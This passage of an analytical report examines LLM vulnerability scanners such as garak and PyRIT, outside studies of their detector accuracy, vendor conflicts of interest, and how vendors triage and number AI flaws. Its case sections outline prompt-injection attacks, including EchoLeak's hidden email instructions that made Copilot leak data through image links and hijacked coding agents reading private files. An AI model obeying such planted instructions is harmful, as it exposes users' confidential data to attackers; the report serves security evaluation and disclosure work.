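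The detectors are another reason for caution. The researchers describe measurements of detector performance as fragile because each new model produces new forms of output. They suggest that a precise evaluation may require people to label replies separately for each model. That is expensive, but it would reveal bias like that in the worked example, where a detector misreads one model's refusals more often than another's.

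The documentation's FAQ says the results do not have scientific validity. A higher pass rate on a probe is better, but scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared. The page on the overall score says that relying on it instead of the full report is a security risk, "without exceptions".

Still, since the paper came out, garak has gained features that make comparison easier. The page on the overall score lists comparing different systems among its purposes, and the Z-scores rank a model against its competitors. Such comparisons are reasonable within limits. The main limit, which the developers state, is that both runs must use the same version and settings. They expect that a model's overall score will probably get worse as new versions of garak come out, even if the model stays the same.

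The program prints a short code called a checksum, and two runs' scores can be compared only if their checksums match. A customer who sees scores in two vendors' advertisements would need both checksums to know whether the scores are comparable.

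## What outside tests of the tools have found

The main outside evidence on the detectors' accuracy comes from two studies by researchers at Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company. They compared the tools' verdicts with those of a person or a more capable language model. In 2024 they ran four tools on the same models, and in 2026 they examined garak alone in more detail. Fujitsu sells its own scanner, so it also has a stake in the results.

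### Four tools on four models

Brokman and colleagues believed their October 2024 paper was the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They tested garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard, which comes from a responsible AI company of the same name. They ran the tools against Cohere's Command R, Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the more than 5,000 hostile prompts in the test sets, nearly 4,000 came from garak and only 330 from PyRIT.

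Each tool first marked the replies with its own detectors. The researchers then read 1,045 attacks and replies, labeled each attack as successful or not, and compared their labels with the detectors'. They left out replies without a clear outcome. This made their labels more reliable, but it probably also made the detectors look more accurate than they are, because detectors are likely to make the most mistakes on borderline replies.

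All four tools made notable errors. Garak had the largest margin of error, at 26 points. The researchers equate this with a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks, but they give no formula linking the two figures. Most of garak's other margins were between about 11 and 18 points.

The 37% also rests on a narrow sample of Command R's replies to what the researchers call context and continuation attacks, which mostly try to draw out prejudiced text. garak had 2,852 such prompts, and the researchers labelled 90, all from two probes named Goodside and Misleading. Fujitsu's 2026 study found that garak's detector for Misleading was wrong 98% of the time. It also found that the detector for Continuation, the only probe the 2024 paper lists in this group, nearly always agreed with a language-model judge. If the detectors behaved similarly in 2024, the 37% reflects one or two bad detectors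 rather than the whole group.

The researchers' examples show how detectors go wrong. One of Giskard's rules treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, although the model had just said it was willing to produce unethical content. One of PyRIT's attacks asked the target for both a refusal and a harmful answer, and the target gave both. PyRIT's judge recognised the harmful answer but decided that any refusal made the whole reply safe. CyberSecEval passed, without explanation, code meant to hide the server a criminal uses to control hijacked computers.

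Giskard also made the opposite error, counting a model's refusal to help someone hack a school's computers as a successful attack. Giskard had used a language model to write its requirements for a good reply, and the refusal didn't meet one of them, which was to give users a way to report problems.

The researchers' labels are also open to argument. One garak detector looked for a character's name followed by a colon. The model took on the character but left out the colon, and the researchers counted this as a successful attack that garak had missed. In the excerpt they reproduce, the model only promises to be cautious and safe. Someone judging the reply by its harmfulness would probably have counted the attack as a failure, as garak did.

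Brokman and colleagues also concluded that garak's attacks were of the highest quality, because they succeeded most often. But those success rates came from garak's own detectors, which the same study had found unreliable. Command R's jailbreak score was 73% on garak and 8% on PyRIT. The two tools used different attacks and different detectors, so the figures can't show how much of the gap came from stronger attacks.

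### Margins that look too small

Some margins of error in the 2024 paper are implausibly small. The paper gives 0.01% on Command R and 0.03% on Llama 3 for PyRIT's jailbreaks, and between 0.05% and 0.2% for garak's gradient-based attacks, which use strings of characters that a program has optimised to confuse a model.

Hand-labelling can't produce figures like these. The researchers labelled 120 of PyRIT's jailbreak prompts, so one wrong verdict would have meant an error rate of about 0.8%. Even with no errors in 120 replies, they could only have concluded with 95% confidence that the true error rate was below about 2.5%.

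One possible explanation is that some entries are fractions printed with a percent sign. If so, garak's margin of 0.12% on Command R would be 12%, and the other tiny entries would also move much closer to their neighbours in the table. This is a guess, but it would affect the paper's conclusion that PyRIT's detectors were the most reliable. A simple average of the printed margins is 8.1 points for PyRIT and 8.8 for Giskard. If the tiny entries are fractions, the averages become 12.3 and 11.2, and Giskard does better than PyRIT. garak and CyberSecEval do worse than both in either case.

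Some of the success rates are odd too. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks started from 20 prompts, so a single run could only produce rates in multiples of 5%, yet the paper reports 9%, 19% and 31%. The researchers may have run each attack several times.

Brokman and colleagues presented the study at a 2025 workshop on responsible AI engineering, and it is unclear whether they corrected the margins for the workshop. The ranking of the two best tools depends on the tiny entries, but the finding that detectors often make mistakes does not.

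### garak's detectors in 2026

Erez and colleagues kept the attacks and replies fixed and changed only the detector, so any change in the score had to come from it. They used 25 of the attack categories in garak, version 0.13.2, to test Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 garak categories in all. The researchers sent up to 100 prompts per category, repeated the scan three times and collected about 23,000 replies. They set the models' temperature, which controls how much replies vary at random, to zero.

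garak's default detectors marked every reply, and so did xAI's Grok-4.1, which had a general description of what counts as a successful attack. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of them in six categories.

Disagreement doesn't show which detector was right, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a third judge for those 22 categories. It received the goal of each attack, the prompt and the reply, and followed a fixed series of steps without seeing the other verdicts. Measured against its verdicts, garak's detectors were right 72% of the time and Grok was right 89% of the time. The 72% leaves out the three categories in which garak and Grok nearly always agreed, so garak's accuracy over all 25 is probably higher.

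The average also hides large differences between categories.

| Attack category | What the attack tries to do | garak's accuracy | Grok's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | Make the model support a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | Make the model write malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | Draw the model into controversial subjects | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN | Get past refusals through role play | 65.7% | 92.3% |
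| Encoding | Disguise a request in code | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| TAP | Let a language model refine the attack | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | Make the model repeat its training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Package Hallucination | Make the model recommend software that doesn't exist | 90.3% | 96.3% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time, so random mistakes can't explain a detector that was right only 2% of the time. Either garak and the verifier used almost opposite definitions of success, or somebody read garak's output the wrong way round. The researchers don't explain it. Without Misleading and MalwareGen, garak's average rises from 72% to about 78%.

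In four categories, garak was more accurate than Grok. One was Leak Replay, where a rule probably works well because it can compare the reply with a known text. Grok used only general instructions, and the researchers suggest that instructions written for each attack could improve such judges.

Upgrading only the worst detectors therefore makes sense. Replacing the first few raised garak's accuracy to 81.9% for an extra $0.15 a scan. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replaced and then fell slightly. As judges, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 82% of the time. A majority vote of these two and Grok was right 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok alone.

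### How far to trust the verifier

The accuracy figures depend on the verifier, GPT-5.2, being right. Only the study's first author checked its verdicts, labelling 200 replies by hand and agreeing with it on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, the verifier had counted a success where the human saw none. The sample averages about eight replies for each of the 25 categories, too few to check the verifier's accuracy in each one. A second person might also have labelled some replies differently, especially on controversial topics, where opinions differ on what counts as engagement.

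Grok should still rank above garak as a detector despite these doubts. Even under the extreme assumption that the verifier was wrong about 7% of replies, and that every mistake counted against garak and in favour of Grok, garak's true accuracy would be 79% and Grok's 82%.

In their abstract, the researchers write that scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction depending on the detector. This claim is harder to defend. They calculate these ranges from Grok's accuracy in each category, so if Grok agrees with the verifier on 80% of replies, they put an interval of 20 points on either side of the score. But a score could be off by the full 20 points only if all of Grok's mistakes went the same way. Usually, some of the successful attacks it missed would cancel out some of its false alarms.

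The 33-point figure is therefore closer to an upper limit for a single category than to a typical error. It also doesn't match the study's accuracy table, where Grok's 59.5% on Topic implies an interval of about 40 points. The figure is for Grok, the better judge, and the same calculation for garak's default detectors gives about 21 points in the median category and 98 in Misleading.

### Errors that differ between models

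Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that a judge can be equally accurate on two companies' models and still distort a comparison between them. In their example, half the attacks succeed against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but its measured success rates are 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

This happens because the judge's error rates differ between the two systems. On the first, it catches 76% of the successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of the failed ones as successes. On the second, it catches 90% but wrongly counts 30%. All the authors work for Microsoft, but their argument applies to the company's own tool, PyRIT, as much as to any other.

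One team found that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based detector and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harm. Such false alarms were rare on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers seldom report how well their judges perform on each model.

In the 2024 Fujitsu paper, garak's margin on jailbreaks was about 11 points for Llama 3 and 16 to 17 for the other three models. The direction of the errors is unknown, and small samples may account for some of the difference.

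The 2026 study is less helpful here. Erez and colleagues conclude that the type of attack matters more than the model because the uncertainty intervals have the same width for all three models. But they define the width by one accuracy figure per attack, apparently pooled over the models. If so, the widths would match even if Grok had been much better at judging one company's replies than another's. The verifier was an OpenAI model, and some of the replies it judged came from another OpenAI model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges favour their own kind of output, and the 2026 study doesn't test for this.

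Measured success rates also depend on the number of tries. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, without a jailbreak. For 83% of the prompts, the model gave at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful. The original evaluation of those prompts reported 31% from a single try, though with a different judge. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, which keep going until they succeed or reach a limit, therefore can't be compared directly with attacks that send one message.

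Some of those 160 prompts, which were written to breach large vendors' policies, weren't harmful either. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten prompts on political activities would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if answered. They judged seven borderline and two harmless, yet a model that answered all ten would have looked unsafe.

### The criticism of CyberSecEval

Erez and colleagues cite *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (2024), a critique of Meta's suite that Suhas Hariharan and colleagues produced with help from a language model. Meta's researchers had listed several weaknesses themselves in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), which introduced the first version. They acknowledged that their static analysis would sometimes flag safe code and miss real flaws. Some test cases came from open-source code that a model might have seen in training. A model that had memorised that code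 would probably reproduce its flaws and score worse than it would on new code. The researchers also sent each model a single request, so the test doesn't measure whether a model could improve its code when asked.

In the 2024 Fujitsu comparison, the four models scored from 10% to 19.5% on CyberSecEval's code tests, with margins of error of 18 to 20 points. Every model's margin was larger than its score. The rules for spotting insecure code may not be the only cause of these errors, because the comparison also included tests of whether a model helps with cyberattacks. *LLMSecCode* (2024) reports that CyberSecEval uses a second language model as the judge in those tests and three others.

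*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examines the use of CodeQL, another static scanner, to check generated code. CodeQL missed vulnerabilities, and a model could also pass the security check with simple code that didn't do what the programmer had asked for. Meta's detector probably has this second problem too, and better rules wouldn't solve it, because a detector that never runs a program can't tell whether it works.

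*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) instead runs the code, using a benchmark called CWEval that tests each program twice. One set of tests checks that the program does its job, and another sends it input designed to trigger a particular weakness. A program fails the security test only if it behaves insecurely, so code that merely resembles a risky pattern passes. But somebody has to prepare a working attack for every task, whereas a rule, once written, can scan any amount of code.

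### Whether Meta's tool favoured Llama

Brokman and colleagues didn't look for bias towards a maintainer's own products, but their figures allow a rough check on Meta, which makes both CyberSecEval and Llama 3. The interpretation that follows is not theirs. The table gives the attack success rates from their paper, in per cent. Lower rates are better.

| Tool and type of attack | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Llama 3's rank |
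|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval, jailbreaks | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.6 | Best |
| CyberSecEval, code | 10.0 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 19.5 | Second |
| garak, jailbreaks | 73.0 | 39.0 | 59.0 | 55.0 | Best |
| garak, gradient-based | 48.0 | 36.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | Best |
| garak, context and continuation | 23.0 | 21.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 | Second |
| garak, code | 74.3 | 45.8 | 82.4 | 65.0 | Best |
| PyRIT, jailbreaks | 8.0 | 7.0 | 30.0 | 9.0 | Best |
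| PyRIT, multi-turn | 31.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 45.0 | Best |
| Giskard, jailbreaks | 56.7 | 10.0 | 17.8 | 7.8 | Second |
| Giskard, context and continuation | 40.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 26.0 | Second |

Llama 3 did no better on Meta's tool, CyberSecEval, than on the other companies' tools, as it should have if Meta's tool had favoured it. It had the lowest jailbreak score on CyberSecEval, garak and PyRIT, and came first or second in all ten rows. Its lead on jailbreaks was smallest on CyberSecEval, where it scored about 4 points below the average of the other three models, compared with 9 on PyRIT, 17 on Giskard and 23 on garak. PyRIT's scores are low overall, which limits the gap in points, but Llama 3's score there was less than half the others' average.

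Even Llama 3's small lead on Meta's tool may not be real. Its 45% score had a margin of error of nearly 11 points, and the other three models all scored within 6 points of it.

The rows are less alike than their names suggest. The 251 prompts from Meta's CyberSecEval that the researchers filed under jailbreaks are prompt injection tests. For code, garak mostly tests whether a model will write malware, while CyberSecEval also measures how often a model writes insecure code by accident. This may be why garak ranks Llama 3 first on code and CyberSecEval ranks it second. The 2026 study also found garak's malware detector wrong about four times out of five, though it tested a later version of garak and other models.

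Llama 3 may have done well because Meta had trained it to refuse more often, or because a model with only 8 billion parameters is too small to follow some of the more elaborate attacks. Similarly, the older OpenAI model in garak's README resisted most of the encodings that worked on ChatGPT. The researchers accessed the models through Azure, and if its content filter was on, GPT-4o would probably have scored worse without it.

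The figures also show no sign that PyRIT favoured GPT-4o, which Microsoft sells through Azure. GPT-4o had the worst score of the four models on PyRIT's multi-turn attacks.

This evidence is weak because it covers one Llama model and one version of each tool from the second half of 2024. It could easily miss a small bias, and errors this large could have masked a lenient detector. But it does make gross favouritism in that version of CyberSecEval unlikely.

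### Fujitsu's own interest

Fujitsu competes with the tools it tested. In December 2024, two months after the first study, it announced a scanner for language models, developed with Ben-Gurion University in Israel, and a set of guardrails. The scanner then covered more than 3,500 known vulnerabilities, though the number depends on what the company counts as a vulnerability. Slides from July 2025 gave a figure of more than 7,700 (Fujitsu, 2025), and Fujitsu's *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026) promotes a database of over 9,000. According to Fujitsu's *LLM vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, the guardrails block attacks with rules generated from the scan results.

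The company would therefore gain if customers came to distrust free scanners, and both studies give them reasons to. Brokman and colleagues also recommended that regulators set a minimum accuracy for detectors. This is sensible, but would also suit a company that sells a scanner and believes its product could meet the minimum.

Fujitsu also has a stake in Cohere, a model vendor with a model in both studies. Fujitsu (2024) announced the "significant investment" in July 2024, three months before the first study came out. ITPro's *Fujitsu partners with Cohere to develop Japanese language AI services* reported that the two companies would base a Japanese-language model, Takane, on Cohere's Command R+. In the 2024 study, Cohere's Command R had the worst jailbreak scores on garak, Giskard and CyberSecEval.

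The researchers also published evidence against their own interest. Their 2026 accuracy table includes the four categories in which garak's free detectors beat the paid judge, and the 2024 team released the replies it had labelled by hand so others could check the labels.

Neither study ran the same test on Fujitsu's scanner, so they don't show whether it judges replies any better. Fujitsu is in much the same position as Microsoft or NVIDIA. In a transparency report on the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* site, it says it uses the scanner to decide whether its AI models and systems are ready to leave development.

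### Nemotron, Phi and Promptfoo

Neither Fujitsu study tested a model made by NVIDIA or Microsoft. The 2026 study used Phi-4, but only to judge other models' replies. Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to have published a check like the one on Meta, running Nemotron and its competitors through garak. Nobody outside Microsoft seems to have done this with Phi and PyRIT either.

Outsiders do test Nemotron without the four tools. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) measures whether models reveal secrets contained in their instructions, and its long list of targets includes several Nemotron models.

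Neither study ran Promptfoo, though Brokman and colleagues described it in a survey of 16 scanners while it was still an independent project. Because OpenAI has since bought it, an outside check of its verdicts on OpenAI's and competitors' models would be especially useful, ideally by people who don't know which model wrote each reply.

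## Who rules on a reported weakness

The company that makes a product normally decides, in a process called triage, whether a reported weakness is officially a security flaw. A detector couldn't settle this even if it judged every reply correctly. The company's staff check whether they can reproduce the problem, whether it counts as a security flaw under the company's rules, and how serious it is. They then fix it or reject it, and they may publish it under a CVE number.

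### From a scan to a report

Suppose a tester scans Microsoft's Copilot with PyRIT and gets 500 hits. Of these, 480 are offensive replies, 19 are jailbreaks, and in the last one a hidden instruction on a web page makes Copilot leak a user's private data. Each hit raises the attack success rate by the same amount, but Microsoft's security staff would treat them very differently.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers outsiders between $250 and $30,000 for reporting a qualifying flaw. The researcher has to describe how an attacker would get in, give the conversation's identification number and show an effect on security that Microsoft can reproduce on the latest version. Microsoft wants flaws in OpenAI's models reported to OpenAI, so the researcher may have to work out whether the fault lies in the model or in the software Microsoft built around it, which is hard to see from outside.

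A weakness in a language model can be hard to reproduce. Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes staff watching a clear video of bad behaviour and still failing to reproduce it. They can't know whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour appears about once in a hundred attempts. At that rate, someone who tried 20 times would have an 82% chance of never seeing it.

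Attack tools repeat each prompt and log the replies, so a tester can report how often the weakness appeared. But the vendor may have changed the model or its instructions since the scan.

Security teams often rate a flaw's severity with CVSS, a standard formula that gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how easy the flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does. Intigriti, which runs bounty programmes, thinks CVSS works when a prompt injection makes a shop's chatbot reveal another customer's order, because that breaches confidentiality. It doesn't think CVSS suits harmful or biased text, where the damage is to people or to a company's reputation.

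### Who issues the numbers

The CVE Program authorises organisations, called numbering authorities, to issue CVE numbers. Many are companies that number flaws in their own products. Computer Weekly counted 450 worldwide, including Microsoft, Google and Meta. NVIDIA is also one, and Rapid7 (2025) and OpenAI both describe themselves as numbering authorities. All five companies behind the tools in this report can therefore rule on flaws in their own products.

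Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). The company can assign CVE identifiers to flaws in software and services that it develops, maintains or distributes.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have a temporary role. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reported that both may issue numbers for flaws their models find in certain software made by others. But the CVE Program's requirements for this pilot bar them from numbering a flaw in a product whose supplier is itself a numbering authority. Microsoft is one, so it would rule on a flaw that an OpenAI model found in Windows.

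Letting suppliers rule on flaws in their own products has practical advantages. A supplier knows its own code, can tell whether two reports describe the same flaw, and can publish the CVE number together with the fix. Rapid7 has this right over its own products, but other organisations rule on most of the flaws that Metasploit's exploits use. NVIDIA maintains garak, makes Nemotron, and has the first say on whether a weakness that a customer finds in Nemotron with garak should get a CVE number.

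### How to challenge a refusal

The CVE Program gives the supplier a "right of first refusal" but not a veto. If the supplier refuses, the next step depends on whether the weakness is already public.

If a reported weakness is public, the supplier has 72 hours to respond. If the supplier declines, doesn't answer or has already announced that it won't number flaws of that kind, a root, an organisation that supervises a group of numbering authorities, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it finds one, it must get another authority to issue a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the catalogue, has one of the top supervisory roles and can issue numbers as a last resort.

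If the weakness is still secret and the supplier doesn't consider it a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure, and the program expects the parties to try to settle the matter themselves first. Publishing therefore gives the researcher a quicker route to an outside ruling. But a researcher who publishes early can lose the reward, since Google and other companies pay only if they have had time to fix the flaw.

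A supplier can confirm a flaw more easily than it can deny one. If it decides that its product has a vulnerability, the other numbering authorities should normally agree. Any party may dispute a refusal, and an authority that can't reach a clear decision should issue a number. A supplier also loses its right of first refusal if anyone requesting a number from it must accept terms that interfere with issuing or publishing one.

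An appeal might not help someone who had reported a jailbreak. A root might well agree with the vendor, because the CVE Program advises against treating the bypass of an imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability. A successful appeal would only add an entry to the catalogue, since the programme can't make a company fix its product or pay a bounty. Microsoft reserves the right to reject bounty submissions at its sole discretion.

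### What the vendors' rules cover

All six companies compared here separate attacks that damage a system or a person's data from attacks that only produce bad text, though they draw the line in different places.

| Company | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No category of their own; the resulting text is a content issue | A security flaw if it exposes another user's data or acts on their behalf | Separate category with no severity rating; no Copilot bounty |
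| Google | Outside the bounty, but Google wants reports | Eligible for some hidden attacks that change a victim's account | Outside the bounty, but Google wants reports |
| OpenAI | No CVE number; separate safety channels | Not named in the CVE policy; could qualify if it endangers systems or data | No CVE number; separate safety channels |
| Anthropic | Separate scheme, which has paid for some by invitation | Accepted in at least one case, in Claude Code | Separate from security flaws |
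| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | For Llama, a separate form from the one for security flaws |
| NVIDIA | A fault in the application, not the model | A fault in the application, not the model | Same reporting page as security flaws |

Microsoft has the most detailed rules. Its severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to Important. Microsoft doesn't count revealing a system prompt as a vulnerability.

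The rating can also depend on how confidential the data is. Reconstructing records from a model's training data is Important if Microsoft classes the records as confidential, and Low if they are public. If garak's Leak Replay probes got a model to repeat text from a published novel, Microsoft would probably rate the finding Low, which earns nothing under the Copilot bounty.

Microsoft lists harmful text under a separate heading, with categories such as hate speech, self-harm and malicious uses. Its staff don't rate the severity of these reports and decide only whether they are in scope for investigation. They consider how detailed the model's reply was and whether the information was easy to find elsewhere, much as Anthropic does when it rates jailbreaks. So of the 500 hits in the example, only the data leak would get a severity rating, and the others could at most lead to an investigation.

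Google changed its rules in October 2025, when *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated bounty programme for AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its makers did not want) are out of scope, though Google encourages people to report them anyway.

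According to Heise online's *Google*, Google does pay for a prompt injection that the victim can't see and that changes the victim's account or a connected product. The two accounts are consistent if Google excludes prompt injection as such but pays for certain kinds of damage done with it. Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* already set rewards of $100 to $13,337 for abuse reports, based on how likely an attack was to succeed and how much harm it would do.

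**OpenAI** excludes jailbreaks, false statements and other ways around its content policies from its CVE policy and directs researchers to its safety channels instead. It issues CVE numbers mainly for software it distributes, and generally not for flaws on its own servers. This makes some sense, because a CVE number is most useful when customers have to install an update. But ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so most flaws in it would never appear in the public catalogue, even serious ones that expose data. OpenAI may publish an account of a flaw it has fixed, but it doesn't have to.

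Because OpenAI published these exclusions in advance, it has, in the CVE Program's terms, documented that it won't assign CVE numbers in such cases. Once a weakness of that kind is public, its finder can ask the root to decide without waiting for OpenAI to reject the report.

**Anthropic**, unusually, has paid for jailbreaks. In August 2024 it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous topics, and in May 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of its filters. Both offers covered only a few kinds of danger, such as help with biological weapons, so a jailbreak that just produced rude text would have earned nothing.

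Anthropic has also accepted a prompt injection as a conventional security flaw. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, found that hidden instructions could make Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, read private files and send out their contents through internet address look-ups. Anthropic fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-55284.

Meta gave Llama users one form for reporting risky content and another for security flaws, and listed both in the models' documentation. Its bounty programme has covered the extraction of training data. It is unclear whether Meta applies the same rules to the Muse models.

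NVIDIA takes reports of security flaws and of what it calls "AI concerns" on the same page. That makes reporting easier, but NVIDIA regards jailbreaks as failures of the application, which suggests that its staff would seldom treat one as a flaw in Nemotron.

Under these rules, a scan and a bounty programme can give opposite impressions of the same product. A tester using Promptfoo might find 40 jailbreaks in an OpenAI model while OpenAI's list of published CVEs stays empty. Both records could be accurate, but a customer would be wrong to take the empty list as a sign that the model resists attack.

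### EchoLeak, a report that Microsoft accepted

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, an Israeli start-up, reported an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's emails, documents and chats to answer its employees' questions. They later named the attack EchoLeak.

The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee, containing instructions for Copilot. The attacker worded them as if they were meant for the employee, so Microsoft's prompt-injection filter didn't recognise them. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and treat the email's text as instructions.

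The instructions made Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information out. Microsoft removed outside links and limited which sites could supply images, but the researchers got around these defences by writing the link in an unusual way and routing the request through another Microsoft service that the browser trusted.

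Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Fortune (2025) that Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April but found more related problems in May. Aim waited until Microsoft had finished the fix, then published its research in June. Gruss warned that the same weakness could affect other companies' agents. Microsoft said no customers had been affected, rated the flaw Critical and published it as CVE-2025-32711, with a CVSS score of 9.3.

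EchoLeak was easy to classify because the victim had done nothing wrong and confidential data left their company. Microsoft could also stop the attack by repairing parts of the system, such as its handling of links and images, without solving prompt injection in general.

Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It still issued a CVE number, and it has continued to do so in such cases. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft also fixed a later Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, on its servers and numbered it CVE-2026-24301. Under OpenAI's general policy, an equivalent flaw in ChatGPT would probably have received no number. Someone comparing the two companies' CVE totals could therefore conclude that Microsoft's assistant was less safe, when Microsoft had only been more open about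 its flaws.

A researcher who finds a similar flaw may not be eligible for a bounty. Microsoft's programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot in February and March 2026 limited eligibility to participants in a particular hacking event.

### Reports that Microsoft and Google declined

In January 2026 John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, published four weaknesses in Copilot. Microsoft had closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". The company blog TecnetOne and the personal blog HackingPassion describe the weaknesses. Direct and indirect prompt injections made Copilot reveal its system prompt. Russell also got a forbidden type of file past Copilot's upload check by encoding it as text, and ran commands inside the isolated environment where Copilot executes code.

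The decision followed Microsoft's published rules, which exclude system prompt leaks and prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Running commands in an isolated environment does little harm if the commands can't reach anyone else's data. The upload check is more debatable because Russell got around a limit Microsoft had set, though the limit may have been there for convenience rather than security.

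Russell argued that the weaknesses weren't inherent to language models, since Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods. Others thought he had only shown what everyone already knew, that language models can't reliably tell instructions from data. Russell's comparison shows that a vendor could block these particular attacks, but not that the attacks put any Copilot user at risk, which was Microsoft's test.

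In the same month, Microsoft fixed another prompt injection in Copilot. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack in which a single click on a link let an outsider take control of someone's Copilot session and extract data from it. Like Russell, the attacker fed Copilot text that it should have ignored, but Microsoft treated Reprompt as a flaw because the attacker used the text to steal someone else's information.

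Google's decision on Antigravity, its programming tool, is harder to defend on those grounds. Antigravity contains an agent that can read a programmer's files, run commands and browse the web. Soon after Google launched it in November 2025, researchers reported that hidden instructions in web pages or files could take over the agent. One of them wrote, in a post that appears in AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), that Google called the problem expected behaviour and a known issue, outside the scope of its programme.

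Willison noted that Google's list of known issues with Antigravity included both data theft and code execution through prompt injection of the agent's browser, and that Google was working on fixes. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger described several more attacks. In one, as in EchoLeak, data leaked through an image that the program loaded automatically. Microsoft had rated that route Critical, whereas Google listed data theft from Antigravity as a known issue that earned no reward.

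Google explained that the agent is cautious about opening sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement", according to Brian Lovin's copy of a forum discussion. So the model usually avoids reading a password file, but nothing stops it if an attacker gets it to try.

A company has a fair reason to exclude known issues, since it shouldn't pay 50 people for the same discovery. Google had also published the list, so programmers could learn of the danger. But Rehberger wrote that Google started documenting the issues publicly only after researchers had begun reporting them. If so, the first researchers couldn't have checked the list before doing the work. Rehberger guessed that the launch had caught Google's security team off guard.

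Microsoft's Copilot rules have a similar exclusion for categories of flaw that the company is already investigating broad ways to fix. Prompt injection could easily stay in such a category for years, because nobody has a complete fix. A vendor can therefore decline every report of an attack that it accepts is real and harmful.

### What the outside lists can decide

Three public lists name weaknesses or attacks in AI systems, and attack tools often label their results with the lists' categories.

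The OWASP Top 10 for language model applications ranks types of risk, with prompt injection first as "LLM01". TechInformed reports that Microsoft refers readers to the list. EchoLeak and Russell's prompt injections both belong under LLM01, yet Microsoft accepted EchoLeak and declined Russell's. Developers can use the category to know what to look for, but not to determine whether a particular finding is a vulnerability or how serious it is.

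The 2025 edition of OWASP's list also includes the leaking of system prompts, which Microsoft excludes. The two positions are still fairly close, because OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. The danger it describes comes mostly from developers putting passwords in the prompt or using it to enforce permissions.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues and numbers the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries that hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button sends the user's assistant a message telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 of these prompts and gave them two ATLAS numbers, one of which is for prompt injection. This classification covers what the companies tried to do, but it doesn't establish whether it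 worked or whether an assistant that obeyed had a flaw that its vendor should fix.

The AI Vulnerability Database, run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, comes closest to a public record of individual findings. It covers ethical and performance problems as well as security, and garak can convert its results into the database's report format. A researcher can therefore record a biased or offensive reply that would never get a CVE number. But the database has no power over vendors. Its editors also cannot easily inspect a closed model, so an entry may depend largely on the reporter's evidence.

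Vendor staff help write these lists. Leon Derczynski, who leads garak at NVIDIA, is on the core team for the OWASP list. Steve Wilson, who leads the OWASP project, works for Exabeam, a security vendor. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE published the forerunner of ATLAS with contributions from NVIDIA and other companies. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the founder of Microsoft's AI red team, helped lead that work.

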